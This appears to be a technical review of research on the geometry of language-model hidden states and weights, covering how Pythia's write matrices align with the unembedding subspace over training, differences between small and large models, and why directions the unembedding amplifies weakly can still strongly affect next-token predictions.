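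By step 256 the gradient overlap is 1.6 times chance, while the weights are still almost randomly oriented. By step 1,000 the overlap is five times chance, and the weights have also turned towards the output directions. This is consistent with the gradients turning first and the weights following as updates accumulate, although a few checkpoints from one run are thin evidence. Li and colleagues place the initial collapse of the hidden states in the learning-rate warm-up, and in Billa's measurements of this model it was over by step 256. The weights therefore turned while the cloud of hidden states was expanding again.

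Even at the peak, 88% of the write matrices' squared size lies outside the subspace. A language model's layers also write information for later layers to use. Alignment can be much closer in small models with a narrow task. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) examines transformers of width 128 that grok, meaning they fit their training examples long before they generalise to new ones. The 11 main directions that the MLP writes and the 11 that the unembedding reads had a mean cosine of 0.885, compared with about 0.25 for random subspaces of that size.

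### Did the weights move, or the subspace?

The unembedding changes during training as well. The similarity between its subspace and the initial one was 1.00 at step 16, 0.72 at step 256 and 0.15 at step 1,000. It then stayed almost constant and ended at 0.135, about what one would expect of unrelated subspaces. Ruscio and Thompson conclude in the May 2026 version of their paper that the subspace is stable from step 1,000 on, but a subspace that is already unrelated to its starting point can keep rotating without changing this similarity. Comparing later checkpoints with one another would show whether it does.

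This movement makes the early rise in RSF harder to interpret, because the write matrices could have turned towards the unembedding or the reverse. Each training step moves the unembedding's row for the correct token towards the hidden state, which contains the output of the write matrices. The unembedding could therefore align with directions that the layers already use, which would raise the RSF even if no write matrix changed.

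We can separate these possibilities by holding the reference subspace fixed. If we compare the write matrices from steps 256 and 1,000 with the same unembedding, any difference in RSF must come from the write matrices. Ruscio and Thompson use fixed subspaces to check the trajectory. They also measure the weight changes between consecutive checkpoints, which separates the movement of the weights from that of the subspace. They conclude that the write matrices acquire their orientation early in pretraining, when the upstream gradients point into the subspace. The fivefold gradient overlap at step 1,000 supports this, since such gradients would push the write matrices towards the subspace.

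The later decline also occurs in OLMo-2-1B and in Amber-7B, a model from the LLM360 project, so it is not peculiar to Pythia's data or architecture. The early rise is harder to confirm in other model families. The first Amber checkpoint that Ruscio and Thompson use elsewhere in the paper comes after 3.5 billion tokens, which is later than the peak in Pythia-410M. A series starting there could show only a decline.

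### The peak, the warm-up and the loss

At step 1,000, Pythia is still in its 1,430-step learning-rate warm-up, and the learning rate is about 70% of its maximum. After the warm-up, the learning rate follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of the maximum at the end of the run, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026). The sum of the learning rates over all steps roughly measures how far the weights could have moved, and less than half a percent of that sum comes before step 1,000.

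The public checkpoints can't show whether the end of the warm-up triggers the decline. The nearest ones are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so the true peak could be slightly before or after the warm-up ends at step 1,430. All Pythia models also share the same warm-up length. Training the same model with a warm-up several times as long would show whether the peak moves with it.

The peak comes before the model has learned to predict well. More than 99% of the training steps remain, and the loss keeps falling through most of the run, though it falls fastest near the start. In the larger Pythia models, Biderman and colleagues found a marked change after step 65,000, when accuracy on some tasks began to depend on how often the relevant terms occur in the training data. For Pythia-12B with four worked examples in the prompt, the gap in multiplication accuracy between common and rare numbers grew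 from 13 percentage points at step 13,000 to 76 at the end, so the model had learned to answer at least three quarters of the questions with common numbers correctly.

The RSF therefore rises as the loss falls during the first 1,000 steps, then falls with the loss for the remaining 142,000. As with the effective rank, a correlation over the whole run would mix these two opposite relations, and with evenly spaced checkpoints it would mostly reflect the second.

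### Where later updates point

To see what later updates change, Ruscio and Thompson compared pretrained models with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions or match human preferences. In 14 such comparisons across the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, the changes to the write matrices had a mean RSF of 1.10 in the unembedding subspace (range 1.03 to 1.21). The mean was higher, at 1.28, in the main directions of the hidden states that enter each layer.

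This could be due to the new objective rather than the stage of training. To separate the two, Ruscio and Thompson trained three short branches from the same Pythia-410M checkpoint, with the same optimiser and number of steps. One continued on ordinary text, one learned from example answers, and one learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The changes to the write matrices had an RSF of 1.42 in all three, so ordinary next-token prediction put no more of the change into the unembedding subspace than the other two objectives did.

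In the May 2026 version of their paper, Ruscio and Thompson linked the orientation of write matrices to the sharp targets of next-token prediction, which has a single correct token at each position. In the October revision, they attribute the orientation mainly to the stage of training. The results from the three branches support the revised explanation, at least for training that starts from an already trained model.

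### Lost, diluted or replaced

RSF can fall from 2.52 to 1.30 without the write matrices losing anything inside the unembedding subspace. Suppose a matrix has a squared norm of 100 at step 1,000, with 12.3 of it inside the subspace. If later training adds 94 outside the subspace and leaves the part inside unchanged, the share inside drops to 12.3/194, or 6.3%, which is the final value. The norm needs to grow by only 39% for this to happen. If the norm had stayed constant, the amount inside would have fallen by about half.

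The RSF does not depend on the size of the weights, so their norms matter too. *Diffract* (2026) finds that weight-matrix norms peaked at around 100 billion tokens and then declined in the pretraining runs it examines. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports a similar peak for the unembedding of a 1-billion-parameter model, whose query and key matrices stopped growing between 120 and 180 billion tokens. If Pythia's write matrices behaved similarly, they kept growing until about step 48,000, and most of the fall in RSF could be dilution by growth outside the subspace. After that, both the norm and the RSF would be falling, so the absolute amount in the subspace would have to shrink. Computing the norms from Pythia's public checkpoints would test this.

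Weight decay makes a third outcome possible. At each step, it shrinks every weight by a small fraction proportional to the learning rate. This alone leaves the RSF unchanged, because the parts inside and outside the subspace shrink by the same fraction. But it also gradually erases old weights, and new updates replace them. *Measuring Structured Predictability* gives a decay coefficient of 0.1 for Pythia. With that coefficient and the 410M model's maximum learning rate of 0.0003, a weight from step 1,000 that received no further updates would shrink to about a tenth of its size by the end of training. With a coefficient of 0.01, 79% would remain.

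At the higher rate, the finished write matrices consist mostly of what training added after the peak, including any structure that it had to keep restoring, so their RSF should be close to that of later updates. The 1.42 from the continued-training branch is close to the final 1.30, although a short branch may not be typical of 142,000 steps. On this account, RSF declines because training replaces weights from a period when the gradients favoured the unembedding subspace with weights from a period when they favoured it much less.

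### The subspace in the hidden states of trained models

Hidden states can align strongly with the unembedding even if the write matrices do not, because a matrix's outputs depend on which parts of it the inputs activate. Ruscio and Thompson measured what share of the hidden states' squared length lies in the unembedding subspace at the middle layer of several models.

The study compared ordinary transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it, with Mamba, Dream-7B and a transformer with random weights. Mamba replaces attention with a running state that it updates token by token. Dream-7B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens anywhere in a text. The chance level in the table is 50 divided by the model's width.

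| Model | Share in the subspace | Chance level | Share relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 | 0.012 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.163 | 0.014 | 11.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.149 | 0.022 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.156 | 0.056 | 2.8 |
| Dream-7B, 10% of tokens masked | 0.029 | 0.014 | 2.1 |
| Dream-7B, 90% of tokens masked | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-370M | 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B with random weights | 0.016 | 0.016 | 1.0 |

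The four trained transformers have nearly the same raw share, roughly five to sixteen times that of the other models. Relative to chance, they differ much more. Qwen2.5-0.5B is narrow, so 50 directions are a larger part of its space, and its share is only 2.8 times chance, not far above the ratio for Dream-7B with few masked tokens. Mamba's share is only a fifth of chance, so its hidden states seem to point away from the subspace.

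In the large transformers, middle-layer hidden states strongly favour the unembedding's leading directions. Those in the random model don't, so the architecture doesn't produce this without training. It is less clear whether the shares reflect predictions about particular contexts, because Ruscio and Thompson don't subtract the mean from the hidden states. A long vector common to all tokens would make the share high if it lay partly in the subspace, even if the differences between contexts lay elsewhere.

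The contrast with Mamba and Dream-7B is also based on one model of each kind, and these differ from the transformers in more than architecture. The decline in Dream-7B from 10% to 90% masking comes from giving one trained model different inputs, so it can't show how the amount of masking during training affects the geometry.

Comparing layers within the same model avoids some of these problems. In four of five transformers, layers whose write matrices had a higher RSF also tended to have hidden states with a larger share in the subspace, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.63. In the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was −0.06, even though its middle layer has the largest raw share in the table. The orientation of a layer's write matrices is therefore an unreliable guide to how closely its hidden states align with the unembedding.

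## Alignment with the output matrix in small and large Pythia models

Ruscio and Thompson compared the unembedding subspace with the weights that write to the residual stream. Xu instead compared the unembedding with the distances between hidden states, which show which contexts a layer places close together. In May 2026, Xu reported that these distances fit the unembedding in all ten models tested, but that Pythia models with a width of 1,024 or less lose the fit at late layers as training goes on. Models with a width of 2,048 or more keep it.

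This result comes from *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, whose abstract is on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML. The paper first appeared on arXiv, but in November 2026 Xu replaced the text there with *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. Its thesis is that distance is a poor guide to what matters for the prediction. The new main text doesn't include the claim about model size. This doesn't refute the claim, but no current paper supports it.

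### Comparing distances

Xu's measure, Subspace PGA, is based on the premise that meaning lies in the distances between hidden states rather than in single activations. It tests whether these distances in a given layer agree more with the unembedding subspace than with random subspaces of the same size.

In an invented example, each context has two coordinates. The unembedding uses only the first, which is 3 for contexts that continue with "cup" and −3 for contexts that continue with "road". The second is 1 for formal text and −1 for informal text. There are four contexts, one for each combination. Training then multiplies the second coordinate by ten and leaves the first unchanged.

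| Pair of contexts (two pairs of each kind) | Distance along the readout direction | Full distance before | Full distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same next word, different style | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Different next word, same style | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Different next word, different style | 6 | 6.3 | 20.9 |

Before the change, the full distances correlate with the readout distances at 0.998 over the six pairs. Afterwards the correlation is −0.45. The diagonal halfway between the two axes serves as a stand-in for a random direction, and distances along it correlate with the full distances at 0.85 before the change and 0.88 after it. The readout distances therefore match the full distances more closely than the diagonal distances do at first, and much less closely later, although the coordinate that determines the choice between "cup" and "road" has stayed the same.

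Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of coordinates and many possible random subspaces. The readout subspace's agreement is reported as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average for random subspaces. If random subspaces scored 0.60 on average with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the readout subspace scored 0.80, z would be 10. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the same difference would give a z of 20. A high z is strong evidence that a layer's agreement is above chance, but it doesn't measure how far above, so z-scores from models of different widths are hard to compare.

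### The difference between small and large models

Xu tested seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B, and three models from other families. The peak z was between 9 and 24, so even in the small models, distances in at least one layer fit the unembedding far better than chance. The small models differ from the large ones in that their late layers gradually lose this fit during training.

According to Xu, small Pythia models lose their alignment with the output matrix while their loss keeps improving. But their loss can't keep improving throughout training on every text, because Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found in *Why do small language models underperform?* that the loss of Pythia models up to 410M on their own training data rises again late in training.

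The loss can fall while the fit disappears, because the unembedding multiplies each direction of the hidden state by a fixed amount. In the invented example, a larger style coordinate adds nothing to the logits directly, but it affects them indirectly because the final normalisation divides the hidden state by its overall size. This would shrink the first coordinate to less than a third of its earlier normalised value. The model could compensate with larger weights in the unembedding, or a later layer could cancel the style coordinate before the normalisation.

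### A few directions that hide the rest

Xu's explanation resembles the example. In the small models, a few dominant directions move away from those the unembedding uses and then determine most of the distances. Removing these dominant directions from the hidden states restored the alignment, so Xu concludes that they mask the predictive structure without destroying it.

The removal test is a good way to tell masking from destruction. If training had shrunk the first coordinate in the example to almost nothing, deleting the style coordinate would leave only noise and would not restore the fit.

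The loss of fit, and any late difference in it between small and large models, more likely comes from changes in the hidden states than in the unembedding, whose leading directions settle early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares these directions between successive checkpoints, after subtracting the average token row. The ten leading directions moved most between steps 128 and 256 in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, and between steps 256 and 512 in Pythia-6.9B, then stabilised. Small movements after that can still add up over a long run.

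In the November paper, Xu also measured the variance of the hidden states at two layers near the end of ten fully trained models, including Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M. The 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies most held 1.3 to 3.4 times their proportional share of the variance, depending on the model. Late layers in small models therefore still concentrate variance in these directions.

The readout subspace can hold more than its share of the variance and still fit the distances poorly. Suppose it contains 5% of the directions and 10% of the variance, twice its share, while a single direction outside it has 50%. The full distances then depend mostly on that outside direction. Random subspaces can match the distances better because they contain a little of that direction, while the readout subspace contains none. In these models, the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies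 least held even more variance than the readout subspace, at 1.5 to 6.6 times their share. Some of the directions that mask the readout subspace's effect on the distances may be among them.

Xu attributes the masking to a capacity trade-off, since a narrow model has fewer directions to hold both the information for predicting the next token and everything else. The removal test doesn't establish this, because alignment would also return if the dominant directions had grown for some other reason. A useful further test would be to remove the same number of dominant directions from wide models. If their alignment rose by a similar amount, masking would be common to all sizes, and only its strength would vary.

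Dominant directions can also matter little in wide models. When Li and colleagues removed the 50 directions with the most variance from Pythia-1B and larger models, accuracy on SciQ barely changed. All of those models are on the wide side of Xu's threshold, so the result doesn't show whether dominant directions matter as little in small models.

### Width, depth and learning rate

The break falls between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. No model in Xu's set has a width between 1,024 and 2,048, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. Width also may not be what matters, since larger Pythia models differ from smaller ones in several ways. Biderman and colleagues' published configurations rule out some of the alternatives.

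| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-layer alignment, according to Xu | lost | kept | kept |
| Width | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Layers | 24 | 16 | 24 |
| Attention heads per layer | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Width divided by number of heads | 64 | 256 | 128 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| Parameters without embeddings | 302 million | 806 million | 1.2 billion |
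| Training tokens per such parameter | 990 | 370 | 250 |

The 410M, 1B and 1.4B models have the same training data, data order, batch size and number of steps, so none of these can explain the difference in alignment. Depth or the number of heads alone can't explain it either, because the 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers and the same number of heads. Peak learning rate alone can't explain it because it is the same for the 410M and 1B models. A combination could still be responsible. For example, the 1B model might keep its alignment because it has fewer layers, and the 1.4B model because of its lower learning rate. Width is a simpler explanation, since one difference accounts for both comparisons.

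But width per attention head and parameter count separate the two groups as cleanly as total width does. The width per head is 64 in the three small models and at least 80 in the four large ones. The evidence therefore supports a difference between small and large Pythia models better than it supports a threshold in width.

The number of tokens per parameter may be the most important of these alternatives. A small Pythia model trains on far more tokens relative to its size than a large one. If alignment erodes only after very long training for a model's size, the large models may have stopped training too early to lose it. This could be tested on OLMo-2 1B, which has the same width as Pythia-1B but a much longer training run. If it keeps its late-layer alignment to the end of training, long training relative to size can't be the whole explanation.

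Ruscio and Thompson found that the write matrices of OLMo-2-1B turn away from the unembedding subspace over training, much as those of Pythia-410M do. This doesn't contradict Xu, because the weights can become less aligned with the subspace without a few directions dominating the distances. But the finding does mean that this loss of alignment can't by itself explain a difference between narrow and wide models.

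The comparison also depends heavily on Pythia-1B, which is an unusual member of the suite. *Learning to Read Out* identifies an anomaly in the model's unembedding at step 116,000, and *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* leaves the model out of a comparison of six sizes from 14M to 1.4B. Without Pythia-1B, the break would lie between 410M and 1.4B. Those two models have the same depth and number of heads but different learning rates.

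### One run per size

Each Pythia size has one original training run on the standard data. With seven runs, a clean split by size is suggestive but not overwhelming evidence. If size were irrelevant and each run had an even chance of losing its alignment, all the models that lost it would be smaller than all those that kept it in 6 of 128 cases, or about 5%. The position of the break is even less certain because it depends on the two runs on either side of it.

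In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more models at each of five small Pythia sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters, with different random starting weights and different batches of text. Most runs of the same size developed similarly, including in how well a simple classifier could identify grammatical and semantic categories from their hidden states. This makes it less likely that a broad geometric trend in the small models comes from one unusual run.

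Two of the ten runs at 410M were outliers, however, with sudden spikes in the loss and unusual final accuracy. If the original 410M run was atypical in its geometry, the true break could lie between 160M and 410M, at a width between 768 and 1,024. Applying Subspace PGA to all ten runs would show how often a 410M model loses its alignment. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410M to limit compute, so the same check isn't possible for larger models.

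Biderman and colleagues trained one copy of each model for the same reason: they estimated that 25 random seeds would cost about $10 million. Their runs on the Pile without near-duplicates would provide a second case on both sides of the break, though with different data.

Even repeated runs would not separate the effects of width and parameter count. One could separate them by training models with equal parameter counts but different widths and depths, keeping the width per head at 64, and measuring them after the same number of training tokens.

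### Narrow geometry in wide models

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) found no effect of width in 18 models from six families, with widths from 2,880 to 8,192. This seems at first to conflict with Xu's result. Guda also described the results in a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

For each prompt, Guda removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the unembedding row of the model's most probable next token. A principal component analysis of what remains, across all prompts, gives the directions along which the prompts differ most. Guda counts these directions with the participation ratio, the measure that Song and colleagues used.

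On 14 short questions, each in 16 versions, the leading group of directions had an average participation ratio of about 4 across ten instruction-tuned models. The ratio was not significantly correlated with width (correlation 0.27, p = 0.42). For example, it was 4.0 in both Llama 8B and Llama 70B, which have widths of 4,096 and 8,192. On 96 story openings, the average was 13.6, again with no correlation with width.

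Guda describes these directions as close to the prediction, although they are perpendicular to the predicted token's row by construction. In the LessWrong post, Guda explains that "close" refers to the order in which the analysis extracts the directions. The result therefore mainly describes the directions with the most variance and doesn't measure how much space a model reserves for predicting the next token. The count rose substantially when Guda included more distinct items in the same number of prompts, but it hardly changed with wording or format.

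The rest of the hidden state doesn't use more directions in wider models either. Its participation ratio on the short questions ranged from 33 to 65, with the two widest models near the middle. Guda concludes that extra width doesn't add effective dimensions, but leaves open why, and whether this would continue in much wider models.

Xu's and Guda's results can both be true, because Xu's concerns the orientation of the dominant directions and Guda's concerns their number. Guda's analysis includes no model on the narrow side of Xu's threshold, so it can't confirm or refute a change there. Cheng and colleagues (2023), whom Guda cites, measured OPT models with widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 and found an intrinsic dimension of around 10 in each. If Pythia behaves like OPT, the difference Xu reports between narrow and wide models probably doesn't come from the number of directions in use.

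Guda's other main result need not conflict with Xu's, because the measured angles are no larger than chance would produce. Averaged over layers, the predicted token's row makes an angle of 84–87° with the main axes of variance, and Guda takes this as a sign that models keep most variation away from the prediction. But at a width of 4,096, a random direction typically makes an angle of about 89° with any one axis and about 87° with a subspace of 12 axes.

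One would also expect large angles to single token rows if the distances fit the unembedding well. Even if all the main axes of variance and all the token rows lay in the same 50-dimensional subspace, a typical row would be about 82° from any given axis, because its length would be spread over 50 directions.

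## Whether distance shows what matters for the prediction

Many measures of a model's geometry depend on lengths. Subspace PGA compares distances between hidden states, and the fraction of write weights in the unembedding subspace covers only the directions in which a step of fixed length moves the logits furthest. These measures are a good guide to the prediction only if changes that move the logits less also change the prediction less. Xu tested this in the November 2026 paper and found a clear exception. Changes to the final hidden state along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average changed the prediction several times as much.

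### Two ways to measure one change

Suppose a change to the final hidden state adds δ_t to the logit of each token t and turns the predicted probabilities p into p′. After subtracting the average of δ_t over the vocabulary, which can't affect the prediction, Xu defines the logit distance as

D = Σ_t δ_t²,

the squared distance that the logits move. The prediction change is

K = Σ_t p_t ln(p_t / p′_t),

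the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to p′. It is the average rise in surprisal that the change would cause if the next tokens really occurred with probabilities p. For small changes, K almost equals the Fisher term,

F = ½ Σ_t p_t (δ_t − m)², with m = Σ_t p_t δ_t.

This is half the variance of the logit changes when each token counts in proportion to its probability.

The difference between D and F is easiest to see when we write both as sums over pairs of tokens t and s:

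D = (1/V) Σ_{t<s} (δ_t − δ_s)²

2F = Σ_{t<s} p_t p_s (δ_t − δ_s)²

In both sums, δ_t − δ_s is the change in the log-odds of token t against token s. D gives every pair the same weight. The 50,304 rows of Pythia's output matrix form about 1.3 billion pairs, and nearly all of them include an implausible next token. F weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities, so almost all of F comes from pairs of plausible tokens.

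Suppose a model reads "She poured the milk into the" and gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of nearly one half each. The table compares three changes that each move two logits by ε. The improbable tokens each have a probability of 0.00001.

| Change to the logits | D | F | F for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cup" up by ε, "glass" down by ε | 2ε² | ε²/2 | 0.005 |
| "cup" and "glass" both up by ε | about 2ε² | about 0 | about 0 |
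| One improbable token up by ε, another down by ε | 2ε² | 0.00001 ε² | 0.0000001 |

With ε = 0.1, D is 0.02 in every row, but only the change in the first row noticeably affects the prediction, raising the probability of "cup" from 50% to 55%. The log-odds of "cup" against "glass" change by 2ε, so this pair accounts for all of 2F, which is 0.25 × 4ε² = ε². It contributes only 4ε²/V to D, about 0.004% of the total. The rest of D comes from pairing "cup" and "glass" with the other 50,302 tokens.

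The first row is also the most extreme case possible. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and D is at least half the squared range of the logit changes, so F can't exceed D/4. Two changes with the same logit distance can therefore differ in their effect by any factor, because the effect can be anywhere from zero to D/4.

### How a weakly amplified direction can matter

A step of length ε along the singular direction v_i changes the logits by εσ_i a_i, where σ_i is the singular value and a_i the pattern over the vocabulary. The logit distance is ε²σ_i² and the Fisher term is ½ε²σ_i² Var_p(a_i), so

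F/D = ½ Var_p(a_i).

The singular value cancels in the ratio F/D, so a direction can have a small singular value and a large ratio. The singular value is small when the rows of the output matrix, taken over the whole vocabulary, differ little along v_i, while the ratio is large when the few probable tokens differ a lot in the pattern a_i. For example, a direction might separate "cup", "glass" and a few dozen other common nouns from one another while the remaining 50,000 tokens all have nearly the same value along it. The unembedding would barely amplify this direction, yet the position along it could determine whether "cup" or "glass" is more probable.

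Xu looked for such directions in ten trained models: the seven Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B, and the 1.7B and 8B base models of Qwen3. Xu ran each model on web texts of 128 tokens and took measurements on the final hidden state at the last token. After sorting the singular directions by singular value, Xu divided them into twenty bands of equal size. The bottom band, with the smallest singular values, contains 102 directions in Pythia-1B.

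Xu changes a hidden state within a band by replacing its component there with the average component over 512 separate texts. This removes whatever distinguished the text from others along those directions and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. For comparison, Xu does the same in eight random subspaces with the same number of directions, and rescales each random change to the length of the band's change for the same text. Without rescaling, the bottom band's changes could have had a larger effect just because they were longer. Hidden states vary more than average along that band, and in eight of the ten models its changes had 2.8 to 5.6 times the squared length of the unscaled random ones.

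### A large average effect from a minority of texts

Over 1,024 test texts, changes in the bottom band produced a logit distance only 0.09 to 0.29 times that of random changes of equal length, depending on the model. But they changed the prediction several times as much, for example 3.5 and 4.1 times as much in the two Qwen models. They changed which token was most probable in 25–48% of texts, compared with 10–29% for the random changes. The average next-token loss rose by 0.17 to 1.23, though the rise was very uneven across texts. In a single text, a rise of 1.23 would mean that the probability of the actual next token fell to less than a third of its earlier value.

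To see where along the spectrum this happens, Xu computes the consequence spectrum. For each band b it is

C_b = (Σ F_b / Σ D_b) / (Σ F_random / Σ D_random),

where the sums run over the test texts and the random changes keep their original lengths. A value of 1 means that changes in the band affect the prediction as much, per unit of logit distance, as random changes do. Over most of the spectrum C_b stays within about a factor of two of 1. It rises steeply over the last few bands and is highest in the bottom band in all ten models, at roughly 12 to 38. Since the size of the singular values cancels, the rise must come from differences among the probable tokens.

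The bottom band matters greatly for some predictions but hardly at all for many others, which the averages don't show. Per unit of logit distance, changes in the bottom band affected the prediction more than random changes did in 83–93% of texts. But they also moved the logits much less, so their total effect on the prediction was larger in only 47–68% of texts. In the median text, they raised the loss by about as much as random changes did, with differences between −0.13 and 0.02. The 10% of texts with the largest differences accounted for 63–115% of the summed difference. A share above 100% means that the differences in the remaining texts added up to a negative number.

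Xu took the two most probable next tokens for each text and measured how much of the difference between their rows in the output matrix lies in the bottom band. The expected share for a random direction is 5%, and the average share in the models' predictions was usually several times that. When Xu sorted the texts into tenths by this share, the loss rose more than under random changes only in the tenths where the average share exceeded 5%.

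Much of this is a property of common tokens in general. Pairs of tokens that Xu drew in proportion to their predicted probabilities already had 7.2 to 10.8 times as large a share in the bottom band as pairs drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. The share for the two leading candidates for a given text was 1.29 to 1.59 times that of the probability-weighted pairs. This makes sense because the singular value decomposition counts each row of the output matrix once, so the many rare tokens influence the leading directions far more than the few hundred common ones do. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) found that the single most amplified direction in the LLaMA-2 models mostly reflects how frequent a token is. Such a direction is of little use for choosing between two frequent nouns.

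The explanation also predicts that the effect should disappear when all tokens are equally probable, because F then gives every pair the same weight, as D does. Xu tested this by dividing all logits by a temperature T, which flattens the distribution as T grows. At T = 0.5, changes in the bottom band altered the prediction 3.6 to 10.4 times as much as random changes did. At T = 8, they altered it only 0.09 to 0.30 times as much, almost exactly the ratio for the logit distance. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the hidden states and the output matrix were the same at both temperatures.

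The effect occurs at all seven Pythia sizes. Xu also repeated the test at earlier positions in the texts, on program code and with two instruction-tuned models. Of the 56 combinations, 55 gave the same result at equal length. The exception was Qwen3-8B after eight tokens of code.

### Removing directions from the output matrix

Companies often compress models by replacing a weight matrix with one of lower rank. The simplest method drops the directions with the smallest singular values, which minimises the error in the matrix itself. If those directions matter more for the prediction than their singular values suggest, this method should work poorly on the output matrix.

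Xu removed 5%, 10% and 20% of the directions by several methods, replacing the removed component with its average and not retraining the model. At every percentage and in all ten models, removing the directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than removing random directions. At 20%, the difference was 0.11 to 1.24. Removing the directions with the smallest singular values also usually changed the logits less, so choosing the method that changed the logits least would usually have meant choosing the worse of the two.

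Xu then ranked the same singular directions by the average Fisher term that removing each one would cause on the 512 separate texts. Removing the lowest-ranked 20% raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 less than removing a random 20%. These directions overlapped by at most 27% with those removed when ranking by singular value.

Distances can still help identify what matters for the prediction, however. In most models, a method that does not use the probabilities worked even better. It selects the subspace whose removal changes the logits least on actual hidden states, so it accounts for both how much the states vary along each direction and how strongly the unembedding amplifies that direction. About half of what it removed at 20% (47–63%) still lay in the four bottom bands, so many weakly amplified directions are dispensable. Ranking directions by the output matrix alone is harmful because it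 ignores which ones the hidden states use.

### Earlier layers and the final normalisation

The directions that the unembedding amplifies least can affect the output noticeably, although they had been thought nearly irrelevant. *HARP* (2025), a method for detecting false statements by language models, treats the smallest singular values as zero, which would mean that anything along their directions has no effect on the output. This approximation is poor in most models. In the ten that Xu examined, the average squared singular value in the bottom band was 31–41% of the average over all directions, and only the Qwen models had a few values near zero. When Xu removed the directions that HARP's default setting selects in Llama-3.1-8B, the most probable token stayed the same in 47% of texts, compared with 68% for random removals of equal length.

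Other work found that these directions affect the output indirectly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the last layers that write mostly along them. Their output makes the hidden state longer, so the final normalisation divides it by a larger number. This shrinks the differences between logits and makes the prediction less confident without favouring any particular token. Xu excluded this effect by keeping the normalisation's divisor fixed. When Xu let the divisor change as it does in the real model, changes in the bottom band still affected the prediction and the loss more than random changes did.

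Before the last layer, the same directions can also matter because they help attention heads ignore the rest of the text. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention, and when no other token is useful to it, it puts most of its attention on the first token. In LLaMA-2 13B, an early MLP marks this token with a very long vector that lies almost entirely along the least amplified directions. When Cancedda removed these directions from the residual stream after one layer at a time in LLaMA-2 models, the loss rose sharply at many layers, mainly because the removal changed the first token. The sharp rise disappeared when Cancedda instead exchanged these components between texts, which leaves the first token as it was.

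The experiment's result at the final hidden state can't be assumed to hold at earlier layers, because later layers can amplify a small change or cancel a large one before it reaches the output. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) found that the largest and smallest singular values of weight matrices inside transformers differ from those of random matrices, which is a sign of learning. But this finding is about the weights and doesn't show how changing a hidden state would affect the prediction.

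The altered states may also be unnatural, since no text may ever produce a state whose bottom component is exactly average. Xu partly addressed this by swapping components between texts. If the model's second choice for the next token of a text was, say, "glass", Xu replaced the bottom component with that of another text for which "glass" was the first choice. In nine of ten models, this clearly moved the odds between the first text's two leading candidates towards the other text's odds, by a median of 15–54% of the gap beyond what random swaps achieved. There was no such effect when the other text was chosen at random.

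### Which measures can miss differences that decide the prediction

Measures that use only the unembedding's leading directions are the most likely to miss directions that matter for the prediction, because they leave out the bottom band completely. One such measure is the fraction of write weights in the unembedding subspace. In Pythia-410M, Ruscio and Thompson's subspace has 50 directions, about as many as the top one of Xu's twenty bands. It is still a reasonable choice, because removing the top band raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom band in nine of the ten models. The top band's effect comes from moving the logits a long way. But when the fraction falls after step 1,000, the weights may be turning towards directions with little effect on the prediction, or towards weakly amplified ones with a large effect. Computing the same fraction for the bottom band would distinguish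 the two.

Subspace PGA has this weakness and a second one, because it treats two contexts as similar when their hidden states are close, even though close states can lead to different choices between plausible tokens. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same objection to ordinary distances between hidden states, and *The Geometric Wall* (2026) extends it to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct hidden states from a small number of features. The usual training objective for these networks penalises a reconstruction error by its length, regardless of how it affects the prediction.

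Effective rank, the participation ratio and the decay exponent weight directions by variance. They include the bottom band, but they can't show whether a direction with a given variance affects the prediction. Variance can overstate or understate that effect. Xu replaced the component of the final state along its directions of largest variance, again 5% of the total. The prediction changed 2.0 to 7.6 times as much as under random changes of equal length, mostly because the logits moved further. A multiple-choice test can miss such changes, which may be why removing the dominant directions hardly affected SciQ accuracy in Li and colleagues' experiment.

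If we double one coordinate of every final hidden state and halve the matching column of the output matrix, all logits stay the same, but the distances, variances and singular values change. So the model's predictions alone do not determine which directions count as weakly amplified. Xu's bands depend on the choice of coordinates, as do the measures they are used to test.

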